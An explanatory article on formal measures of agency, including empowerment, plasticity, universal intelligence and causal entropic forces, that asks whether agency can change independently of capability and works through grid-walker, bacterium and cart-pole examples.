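# Formal measures of agency and whether they come apart from capability

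## What it takes to measure agency apart from capability

Agency, broadly, is a system's power to act on its own behalf. Capability is how well the system can do a task at full effort. People and most animals have a good deal of both, so everyday speech seldom needs to separate them. But researchers in robotics, artificial life, biology and AI have tried to measure agency by itself, which raises the question of whether a system's measured agency can change while its capability stays fixed.

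The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has little capability but might still count as an agent. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to run for longer, so it drifts towards the source. It does this with very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, estimate that it takes in about 0.01 bits per second where the concentration varies over a centimetre or so. Telling whether the concentration is rising or falling before every tumble would take about one bit per second. Yet the bacterium feeds and maintains itself, and nobody sets its task.

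The chess program Stockfish is the reverse case. Version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and Stockfish's developers report that it consistently wins engine championships. Yet it does nothing until someone gives it a position, and it doesn't seem to care whether it wins. The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in a 2018 lecture that robots will not take over because no computer has motives. *meh bots* (2018), a blog post on the lecture, accepts that current computers have no motives but finds no convincing reason why a computer could never have them.

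AI safety researchers care about the difference between agency and capability because goal-directed systems could become capable adversaries if their goals conflict with human interests, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Whether developers could build very capable AI as a tool depends on whether capability can grow without agency. Building such a tool is the hope behind the proposal known as Scientist AI.

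### Policies, capability and bits

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a small game that can illustrate most of the definitions. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Always guess one" is a policy that earns 50 cents a round on average, since exactly one head shows half the time. "Guess at random" is another policy, and it earns 33 cents on average.

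Capability is the best the player can do, which may differ from what the player does. Someone who has worked out the odds but guesses at random from boredom has a performance of 33 cents and a capability of 50. A tester sees only performance, so every estimate of capability depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the player's best. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by defining capability as what an AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

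The remaining terms come from information theory. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The number of heads in the game has an entropy of 1.5 bits, since its possible values have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter.

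Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, in your uncertainty about one variable when you learn another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Suppose the player peeks at one coin. Uncertainty about the number of heads falls from 1.5 bits to 1, so the mutual information between the coin and the count is half a bit.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between an input and an output over all ways of choosing the input. A light switch that does the opposite of what the user wants one time in ten has a capacity of $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits per press, which the user reaches by choosing "on" and "off" equally often. If the user always chooses "on", the mutual information for their actual choices is zero, but the capacity is still 0.53 bits because it depends on the choices they could make.

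### Watching a system and intervening on it

Mutual information has no direction, so it is a poor guide to influence. An *E. coli* cell that ignored the attractant would still show mutual information between its movements and the concentration it meets, because the concentration around it rises when it swims up the gradient. Mattingly and colleagues therefore split mutual information into two directed flows, one from behaviour to signal and one from signal to behaviour, and only the second lets a cell climb the gradient.

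To estimate how much information an *E. coli* cell takes in, researchers held cells still in a small flow chamber, stepped the attractant up and down by 10 per cent, and recorded the response of an enzyme at the start of the signalling pathway. Because the cells could not change what they sensed by swimming, any consistent response to the steps had to come from the chemical. Combining these responses with the tracks of free-swimming cells, the researchers found that the bacteria climb gradients at about 66 per cent of the highest speed their information allows, so they use what they sense rather well. Their sensing is much poorer. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports that in shallow gradients the cells encode at least a hundred times less information than the arriving molecules carry, because of noise in the cells' own signalling.

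Holding the cells still and changing the chemical by hand is an intervention, because the experimenter sets a variable instead of only recording it. Interventions can also test for goals. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a Mr Jones runs a sprinkler and his grass is green. Forcing the sprinkler on or off shows whether it affects the grass, but not why Mr Jones waters. To learn that, one would replace the lawn with a variety that needs less water, let him find out, and see whether he waters less. If he does, the consequences of watering were driving his behaviour. He has to find out early enough to adapt his policy to the change. Even a long record of his past watering might not show whether the sprinkler affects the grass or why he waters.

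### Universal intelligence as a yardstick of competence

To say that agency changed while capability did not, one needs a measure of capability. The most general on offer is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter surveyed expert definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then turned into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

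Here $\pi$ is the policy under test and $\mu$ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or, in principle, a whole world, as long as a computer could simulate its probabilities. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum.

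In a toy version with two environments, of 3 and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that is perfect in the complex environment and useless in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in each scores 0.063, about sixty times as much. That is why Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI scores highest, but it is a theoretical agent that nobody could build, because no program can compute $K$.

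*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recommends the measure because it captures what matters for control, since an agent with a much higher score will typically prevail over one with conflicting goals in the same environment. Few measures of competence are as broad, but this one is less suited to separating competence from agency because it assumes that whatever it scores is an agent.

Legg and Hutter's earlier, shorter account, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), names three components that the definition requires, an agent, an environment and a goal, but the formula doesn't test for any of them. Anything that produces outputs can fill the place of $\pi$, including a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The goal comes from outside, as reward from the environment. $\Upsilon$ measures only success, so it can't show whether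 a system is an agent. When answering the objection that a giant look-up table of prepared answers would count as intelligent, Legg and Hutter say that they do not care how a machine succeeds. They set aside a system that had intelligence but no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence, as unobservable and of no practical consequence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) likewise treats measuring the intelligence of an agent without goal-driven behaviour as inconceivable.

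The measure $\Upsilon$ is therefore slightly biased toward agency. A system can score very high only by behaving as though it were pursuing reward across many environments. If agency is defined as behaviour of that kind, a very high $\Upsilon$ implies agency by construction. The bias is weaker for narrower sets of tasks. In the coin game, the guess affects only the payout, not the coins, so a pure predictor could excel at a thousand such games while affecting nothing but its own score.

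A different objection is that the weights depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2006 that switching machines could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is not guaranteed. They pick an arbitrary computable policy and construct a machine that gives enormous weight to one world, which behaves normally as long as the system follows the policy and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. With suitable machines of this kind, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weighting itself, arguing that Occam's razor (prefer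 the simplest hypothesis that fits) does not justify it.

In practice, researchers measure capability with narrow metrics such as reward on one task, a benchmark score, or an Elo rating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even people who agree on the list of capabilities would still have to agree on how to weight them. Legg and Hutter illustrate how much the choice of measure matters by remarking that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the test were survival or number of offspring. Researchers can study whether agency separates from capability without settling how to measure capability in general, as long as they fix the tasks and their weights before measuring agency and don't change them afterward.

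### Three tests of separation

We can first check from the definitions alone whether agency or capability can change while the other stays fixed. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with many relationships between the agent's actions and its observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum. A policy that affects everything earns the same reward as one that does nothing, so influence can vary while performance cannot. No experiment can produce a case that the definitions rule out, but showing that they allow one leaves open whether evolution or training would produce such an agent.

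Agency is even easier to separate from capability when the two are defined to differ. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for agency. An agent's state must leave its action partly open, $H(A \mid S) > 0$; its action must affect what follows, $I(A; S' \mid S) > 0$; and prediction must be harder in one direction of time than in the other. Intelligence also requires learning, monitoring one's own learning, and reorganising what one senses and does when learning fails. The paper concludes that current AI has agency without intelligence, which is close to the opposite of the usual verdict on chess programs. Much of this conclusion follows from how the paper defines the two terms. A machine that picks its moves by coin toss meets the first two requirements for agency whenever its moves affect what follows, while a chess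 program that always plays the same move in the same position fails the first.

Testing whether agency and capability are correlated requires measuring both in many systems. A correlation of 0.6 would leave 64 per cent of the variation in one unaccounted for by a straight-line relation with the other, so there could be many exceptions. The result also depends on which systems are sampled. Among language models, size might raise both measures and make them look inseparable. In a population that evolution has already filtered for success, capability may barely vary, so a correlation near zero would be little evidence that the two are unrelated.

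The third test, double dissociation, comes from neuropsychology. Suppose a brain injury impairs a patient's speech but not their comprehension. Speech and comprehension might be separate faculties, or they might draw on the same resource, with speech failing first because it is harder. A second patient who can speak but has lost comprehension makes the shared-resource explanation much less plausible. Applied to agency and capability, the test requires one change that shifts the agency measure but not capability, and another that shifts capability but not the agency measure.

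Showing that agency can change while capability holds steady is easier than also showing the reverse, but such evidence is easy to overrate. Hafez and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, froze its policy, and disturbed its body, its sensors or its surroundings. Their information measures, which track how closely state, action and outcome are related, flagged 89 per cent of 168 disturbances, against 44 per cent for a monitor that tracked reward. This suggests that the interaction changed in many runs where success did not. But some of the gap probably reflects detection speed. The information measures typically detected a disturbance after 42 time windows and the reward monitor after 184, because reward adds up over many steps, so a failure to detect a drop in reward is weak evidence that reward held steady. The experiment also did not show success changing while the interaction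 stayed the same.

The bacterium and the chess program form a loose double dissociation. But they also differ in nearly everything else, from chemistry to purpose, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Two interventions on one system would give much stronger evidence.

### Four senses of agency

Whether any of these tests succeeds depends on what "agency" means. MacDermott and colleagues count at least eight dimensions of agency, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns against reducing it to a single task score. Most measures that researchers have applied to specific systems capture one of four things: a system's influence over the future, its self-determination, how well a goal explains its behavior, or how it uses its capabilities.

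Influence is the difference that a system's actions make, or could make, to what happens later. It can vary while capability stays fixed. The same language model has little influence when only its developers can talk to it and a great deal when millions of people can. Influence also depends on which variables one considers. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no influence over the lawn, but he can still change his own position by walking round the garden.

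Self-determination is the degree to which a system's states and actions come from within rather than from its surroundings. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* traces the idea to the biological view of a living thing as a network of processes that keep producing one another and thereby keep the organism distinct from its surroundings. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its activity, and act by its own norms. The bacterium does well on all three criteria, while Stockfish does badly because it acts only when given a position and its norm comes from the rules of chess.

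The ranking may reverse if agency is defined in terms of goals. In this sense, a system is an agent to the extent that its behaviour can be explained by supposing that it pursues something. For example, anyone who supposes that Stockfish is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. MacDermott and colleagues similarly rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above humans for coherence, though far below them in the range of things it can do. Of the four senses, this one is closest to competence, because a hopeless player's moves are hard to explain by a wish to win, even if the player has that wish.

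The bored guesser in the coin game could earn 50 cents a round but earns 33, the same as blind guessing, because he doesn't use his capabilities. On a score of how fully players use their own capabilities, a weaker player who tries his hardest would rank above him. Such scores remove capability from the comparison by design, but they require an independent estimate of what the system can do, and any error in that estimate carries over into the agency score.

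## Empowerment, worked out for a walker on a grid

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a widely used measure of influence, in 2005. They wanted a number that could guide an animal or a robot when it has no particular task, and that would take the same form for money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared.

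Empowerment is the channel capacity from a system's next few actions to what its sensors register afterwards. For $n$ actions, starting from state $s$:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S' \mid s)$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that the system fixes in advance, $p(a^n)$ is the probability of each sequence, and $S'$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The formula also uses the probability of each reading given each sequence, which depends on the system's body and surroundings. Researchers get these probabilities from a model or by intervening.

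### Thirteen cells

The first illustration of empowerment was a walker on a grid. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. If it walks into a wall, it doesn't move. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one cell, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell, which is highest when all the reachable cells are equally likely. Empowerment is this maximum, which equals the logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

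The walker can choose from 25 two-step sequences of actions. From the middle of the grid, these lead to 13 different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. From a corner they lead to six, which gives 2.58 bits. In the 10-by-10 maze that Klyubin and his colleagues used, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to about 11 to 46 reachable cells.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a gust of wind drops the mid-grid walker on a random one of the 13 cells in one walk out of five. Even someone who knew which sequence the walker had chosen would have 1.35 bits of uncertainty about where it ended up. Empowerment falls to 3.70 − 1.35 = 2.35 bits, which is less than the walker would have in a corner with no wind. If the gust strikes half the time, 1.05 bits remain. If it strikes every time, empowerment is zero, because the walker's actions have no effect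 on where it ends up.

### Finding the maximum

In these examples, symmetry shows that the walker should aim for every cell equally often. Most cases are less tidy, and the usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence $a$, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome over all sequences: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \dfrac{p(s' \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s' \mid b)}$.
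3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
4. Take the average of $d(a)$ as the estimate of empowerment, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

For the mid-grid walker without wind, each of the 25 sequences starts with a probability of 0.04. Five of them end where they began (staying twice, or stepping out and back), so the starting cell has a probability of 0.2, and each of these five has $d = \log_2 5 = 2.32$. Only one sequence ends two cells north, with $d = \log_2 25 = 4.64$. The average over all 25 is 3.54 bits. Step 3 then multiplies the probability of each of the five by 5 and that of the sequence ending two cells north by 25. With the other sequences adjusted in the same way, all reachable cells become equally likely, and the estimate reaches 3.70 bits after one round. With noise, the estimate generally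 takes more rounds to converge.

The number of sequences is a bigger problem. It rises from 3,125 at five steps to almost ten million at ten, and the work per round can grow with the square of that number.

The search is needed because the simpler assumption, that the system chooses its actions uniformly at random, can understate its influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a system with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under uniform choice, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum puts half the probability on the last action, so the system's empowerment is about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, as it should be for a system that can choose between two outcomes.

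### The expert and the random mover

Taking the maximum over all distributions also removes the system's actual policy from the formula. Two walkers with identical bodies in the middle of the grid both have an empowerment of 3.70 bits, even if one is an expert that knows the way to some food and always takes it, while the other moves at random. Philippe Capdepuy, who extended empowerment to systems that respond to feedback, writes, "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." Salge and colleagues say that the calculation assumes a controller that is free to act, whatever strategy it follows.

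If agency is influence and empowerment measures it, then agency and capability can each change without the other. Training the random mover to find food raises its capability but not its empowerment. Carrying the expert into a corner lowers its empowerment by 1.12 bits but doesn't affect its skill at chess. This is a double dissociation, though it follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. It also depends on the task. If the task is to reach any named cell within two steps of the middle, being in the corner lowers both empowerment and performance.

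*Effective* empowerment takes the policy into account by measuring the information that the walker's actual choices carry. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) contrasts it with the *potential* empowerment defined above, and researchers have also estimated effective empowerment for language-model agents. If anything, this measure penalises purpose, since the random mover, choosing uniformly among its 25 sequences, would score 3.54 bits, and the expert, which always takes the same route, would score zero.

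*Active Inference* (2026) describes another option, "true empowerment", which would count only what an agent can actually do. Once an agent has preferences or optimises an objective, fewer distributions over actions are available to it, so its true empowerment shrinks. A strong enough preference would presumably bring the expert's true empowerment back to zero.

### Seeking empowerment takes skill

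A walker needs no competence to have empowerment, but it does need some to act to increase it. Take a walker that starts in a corner and always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest two-step empowerment. The number of cells it can reach in two steps rises from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and then 13 after four moves, when the walls no longer limit its two-step reach. To do this, it has to know where the walls are and work out what it could reach from each neighbouring cell. A walker that doesn't know where it is has the same empowerment in that corner but may never leave.

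Jung and colleagues tested this strategy on simulated machines that are hard to control. At every step, the controller predicted the state each available action would lead to, computed the empowerment of that state, and took the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

The simplest machine was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go. Looking three steps ahead, the controller swung it back and forth to build up energy, raised it and kept it balanced. The controller had not been given this goal, but it behaved nearly the same as one optimised for it. The same method kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. With five steps of lookahead, it also swung a two-link robot gymnast into a handstand, although here the researchers had supplied a special balancing action that works close to the upright position.

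The controller achieved these impressive results with an accurate model of the machine, and the researchers chose the horizon and the amount of noise by trial and error. Without a good model and enough lookahead, it could not have followed the strategy. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) found that empowerment-seeking agents in a world of blocks also rebuilt their surroundings in ways that suited their particular bodies.

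The expert and the random mover are therefore only sure to have equal empowerment while they are in the same state. A novice and an expert on identical upright bicycles have the same empowerment, but a minute later the novice may be on the ground, where the simulated rider's empowerment is zero. Averaged over a lifetime, empowerment will often be higher for more competent systems. The link is loose, however, because a skilled system may pursue a goal that leaves it with few options, such as food at the end of a narrow tunnel that an empowerment-seeker would not enter.

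### The prisoner

Locking the expert in a two-by-two cell reduces its two-step empowerment to 2 bits, and chaining it to the floor reduces its empowerment to zero. But a prisoner can still make plans, hold to principles and refuse to cooperate, and most people would say that prison takes away freedom but not agency.

One reply is that the prisoner has more influence than the grid suggests. If they can answer a guard's question with yes or no and hear their own answer, including speech among the actions and sensors adds at most one bit. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a gagged prisoner would lose that bit. A better reply is to accept the result, since Salge and colleagues list being free and not imprisoned among the preferences that empowerment should explain, so the measure works as they intended.

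If we accept the result, empowerment is a property of a system and its surroundings together. Any system, however able, has zero empowerment in an environment where its actions have no effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the actions of others as noise in each agent's channel, so a neighbour that pushes harder can lower an agent's empowerment without changing the agent. Anyone who thinks of agency as a lasting trait, like courage or intelligence, will need a different measure.

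### Sensors, horizon and boundary

Empowerment also depends on choices the researcher makes, such as what the system can sense. In another early grid world, the walker could push a box. When it couldn't sense the box, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. Adding a sensor for the box raised its empowerment near the box, although its power over the world hadn't changed.

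Empowerment depends just as much on the horizon, the number of steps the walker looks ahead. With a horizon of one step, a walker in a small room scores the same as one in an open field, provided no wall blocks its next step. With a horizon of 18 steps, a walker on an open 10-by-10 grid can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere, the same in a corner as in the middle.

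The usual reply is that these choices are part of the question, and that comparisons are fair as long as everyone makes the same ones. This works for two walkers on one grid but is much less convincing for a bacterium and a chimpanzee, which share no sensors or time scale. Putting all organisms on one scale therefore looks optimistic.

The boundary of the agent is harder to settle. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, gives two tests for catching mistakes. First, a system with only one possible action should score zero at every horizon, even if it moves, and it scores zero in his simulation. Second, when an external clock determines what happens next, the agent appears to have one bit of empowerment if the modeller wrongly treats the clock as one of its actions, but scores zero if the clock is correctly treated as part of the environment.

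Tsiokos also defines *feasible empowerment*, which counts only action sequences whose total resource use does not exceed the agent's starting supply. If each move uses one unit of energy and staying put uses none, a walker with two units still has 3.70 bits. With one unit, the same walker in the same place can reach only five cells, for 2.32 bits, and with none it has zero.

The expert and the random mover have equal empowerment only if they differ only in which actions they choose. If practice has also made the expert's moves more reliable, the expert has more empowerment. In one simulation, Tsiokos gave the agent a skill level that reduced how often its moves went astray. As skill rose from the lowest level to the highest, median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. Skill affected empowerment here because Tsiokos had built it into the dynamics, where it changed how reliably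 the agent carried out its actions, not which actions it chose.

### Plasticity, the mirror image

A wind-up toy that could go anywhere but never reacted to anything would be an odd sort of agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore pair empowerment with *plasticity*, the influence of what an agent observes on what it does. For a given agent in a given environment it is a directed flow of information:

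$$I(O \to A) = \sum_{i} I(O_{1:i}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Here $O_{1:i}$ is everything the agent has observed before its $i$th action, $A_i$. Each term measures how much these observations reduce uncertainty about $A_i$ once the earlier actions are known.

Plasticity depends on the policy, so it can distinguish the two walkers. On the windy grid, an expert that corrects its course after each gust has some plasticity, while a random mover that ignores its sensors has none. But a walker can have plasticity without being competent, since one that responded to every gust by walking into the nearest wall would have it too. On the calm grid neither walker has any, because a deterministic environment gives an agent no new information.

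The mirror in the title comes from swapping the roles of agent and environment. The agent's observations are the environment's actions, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment. More chips give Alice more possible bets, which raises her empowerment and lets Bob be more plastic.

Abel and colleagues also prove a trade-off between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity. Measured over the same period, the two cannot add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse has a lot to react to but controls nothing. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls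 the light. The theorem applies to the information a particular agent actually exchanges with its environment, so "empowerment" here means the effective kind.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) computed an extreme case in a world with two states and two actions. The policy that maximised plasticity had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero bits of empowerment. In a larger world with two rooms, the agent that maximised plasticity headed for the room where every action had a random result.

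Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat meets this condition if one uses potential empowerment, but not if one uses effective empowerment. It reacts to the temperature, so its plasticity is positive. It could switch the heating on or off at any time, so its potential empowerment is also positive. But the temperatures it has read fully determine when it switches, so its effective empowerment is zero.

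### Influence over what nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, including those that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that chooses what a person can control. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can give them a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or it can let them reach whichever goal they like. The board gives them 9 bits of empowerment and the option to reach any goal gives them 3.70 (by coincidence, the same as the walker's), so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the board.

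The alternative they consider is *individual power*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities that the person would reach each goal if they pursued it. For the two walkers, we can treat each of the 13 cells as a possible goal. The expert can reach any of them for certain, so its individual power is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. The random mover behaves the same way whatever its goal, so its chances of ending in each of the 13 cells add up to 1, and its individual power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

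This is a sensible result for the walkers, but individual power produces it by measuring what they can achieve. That makes it close to a measure of capability, so it can't show whether agency and capability differ.

Suppose that a person can reliably achieve any one of $N$ mutually exclusive goals. An observer could tell from the outcome which goal the person was pursuing, and that information can only have reached the outcome through the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the person's empowerment must therefore be at least $\log_2 N$ bits, provided that it is measured over the same period and outcomes. So a system that can bring about many different results at will cannot have low empowerment over them. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high capability, as the switches show. High capability guarantees some empowerment on tasks that involve changing the world the sensors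 report, but a system can be highly capable at other tasks with no empowerment at all.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by the minimum that individual power guarantees. The average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.58. Agreement is probably lower elsewhere, because every outcome in these environments was somebody's possible goal, so no useless switches inflated the empowerment scores.

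## A cart that balances a pole without being given a goal

Empowerment counts the futures that a system can choose between. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a measure that counts all the futures a system might have, whether or not it chooses them. They simulated a force that pushes a system towards states with more such futures. In one simulation, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it there without being given that goal.

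The idea comes from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled shapes than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this an entropic force, and its strength is the temperature times the slope of the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this form, but instead of the arrangements a system could be in now, they considered the paths it could follow from now until a fixed time $\tau$ later. The *causal path entropy* of a present state $X$ is

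$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $x(0)$ is the present state, $x(t)$ is one path of duration $\tau$, and the integral runs over all such paths. Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ only sets the units, so we can measure the entropy in bits. A system with a single possible path has zero causal path entropy, and one with eight equally likely paths has 3 bits.

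The *causal entropic force* is the slope of this entropy at the present state $X_0$, multiplied by a constant:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The constant $T_c$, the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. The force vanishes if the horizon $\tau$ is zero, if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere, as in empty space.

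### The simulation loop

No program can add up every path, so a simulation has to sample them. For the cart and pole, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. Record the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole.
2. From that state, run many virtual futures of length $\tau$, buffeting the cart with random kicks, and note the first kick in each.
3. Estimate how diverse the paths are that follow each first kick.
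4. Average the first kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse futures.
5. Push the real cart with the result, scaled by $T_c$, for one short time step. Then discard the virtual futures and start again.

*Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) applies the force to crowds of discs and describes one way to do the third step. The method estimates the area $\Omega$ over which each virtual path spreads and weights the path's first kick by $\ln(\Omega/\bar\Omega)$, where $\bar\Omega$ is the average area. Suppose a wall on the left limits the path after a one-unit left kick to an area of 1, while the path after a one-unit right kick has an area of 3. The weights are −0.69 and 0.41, so the weighted kicks average 0.55 units to the right, and the disc moves away from the wall.

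### Four demonstrations

The simplest of Wissner-Gross and Freer's systems was a particle in a box. It moved to the middle, where it was farthest from the walls. If it had diffused, its most likely position would have remained its starting point.

In the second system, the force acted on the cart but not on the pole. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the cart balanced the pole because an upright pole can reach any other angle using little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so it would have fewer possible ways of moving.

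The other two systems were modeled on tests given to animals such as chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. It knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each moved under its own force. They lined up and pushed down together on the two ends of a string, which pulled a third disc within reach.

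An animal has to work out such a solution or stumble on it. In the simulation, some of the virtual futures presumably freed the trapped disc by accident, and because a loose disc can go to many places, the simulation gave more weight to the first kicks of those futures. Interesting behaviour also depended on a push that was strong compared with the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and on a horizon longer than the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle.

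Wissner-Gross and Freer offer this as a first step towards a physical theory of intelligence. They suggest that adaptive behaviour may simply result from a system acting to keep its future as diverse as possible. Agency and competence would then be the same tendency. Empowerment, by contrast, is distinct from competence, because an expert and a random mover can have equal empowerment. Hornischer and colleagues go further and equate "cognitive competence" with maximising one's hypothetical moves. They compare this to chess, where a player loses when no move can save the king. But checkmate ends the game for the winner too, so a player who only wanted to keep moving would have no reason to deliver it.

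### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short reply to the paper, argues that the formula gives no force at all in the simpler demonstrations. If a system's next state depends only on its present state and some random noise, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies that the individual steps add. In one dimension, with Gaussian noise and $T$ steps,

$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\langle s(x_t) \big\rangle, \qquad s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\nu(x)\big)$$

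where $\nu(x)$ is the variance of the noise at $x$ and the angle brackets average over the places the system could have reached by then. If the noise is the same everywhere, every term is the same, and the sum is $T$ times a constant. It doesn't depend on the starting point $x_0$, so its slope is zero and so is the force.

If a walker tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to go left or right, each toss adds one bit, so three steps have a path entropy of 3 bits from any starting cell. Gravity and springs don't change this, because they shift where the next step lands without adding to the uncertainty about it. By this calculation, a hanging pole has exactly as much path entropy as an upright one.

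Some kinds of wall change the result. Suppose the coin-tossing walker stops for good when it hits a wall at the left end of its corridor. Starting next to the wall, it has a three-step path entropy of 2 bits, because half the time it stops after the first toss. One cell further away it has 2.75 bits, and beyond that it has the full 3. This slope in entropy produces a force, although Kappen says the walls would then be responsible for all of the behaviour. If the wall instead bounces the walker back into the cell it came from, each toss still has two distinct results, so the path entropy is 3 bits everywhere and there is no force. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation gives zero probability to paths that leave the permitted region, which suggests a wall that stops the walker, but Kappen points out that they describe all their collisions as elastic, which means the walker bounces.

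The cart most likely moved because the simulation measured something slightly different from path entropy. An upright pole magnifies every small nudge, so its virtual futures end far apart, while those of a hanging pole stay close together. The spread of the futures therefore depends on the starting state even when their path entropy doesn't. The areas in Hornischer and colleagues' estimate measure this spread. If Wissner-Gross and Freer's software did something similar, it would have produced a force that their exact formula doesn't contain.

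Kappen allows one exception. If some of the variables are hidden, the visible ones no longer depend only on their own last values, and the entropies don't add up so simply. He suggests this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles. But Wissner-Gross and Freer write that they measure path diversity over all of a system's variables, so they can't easily use this explanation.

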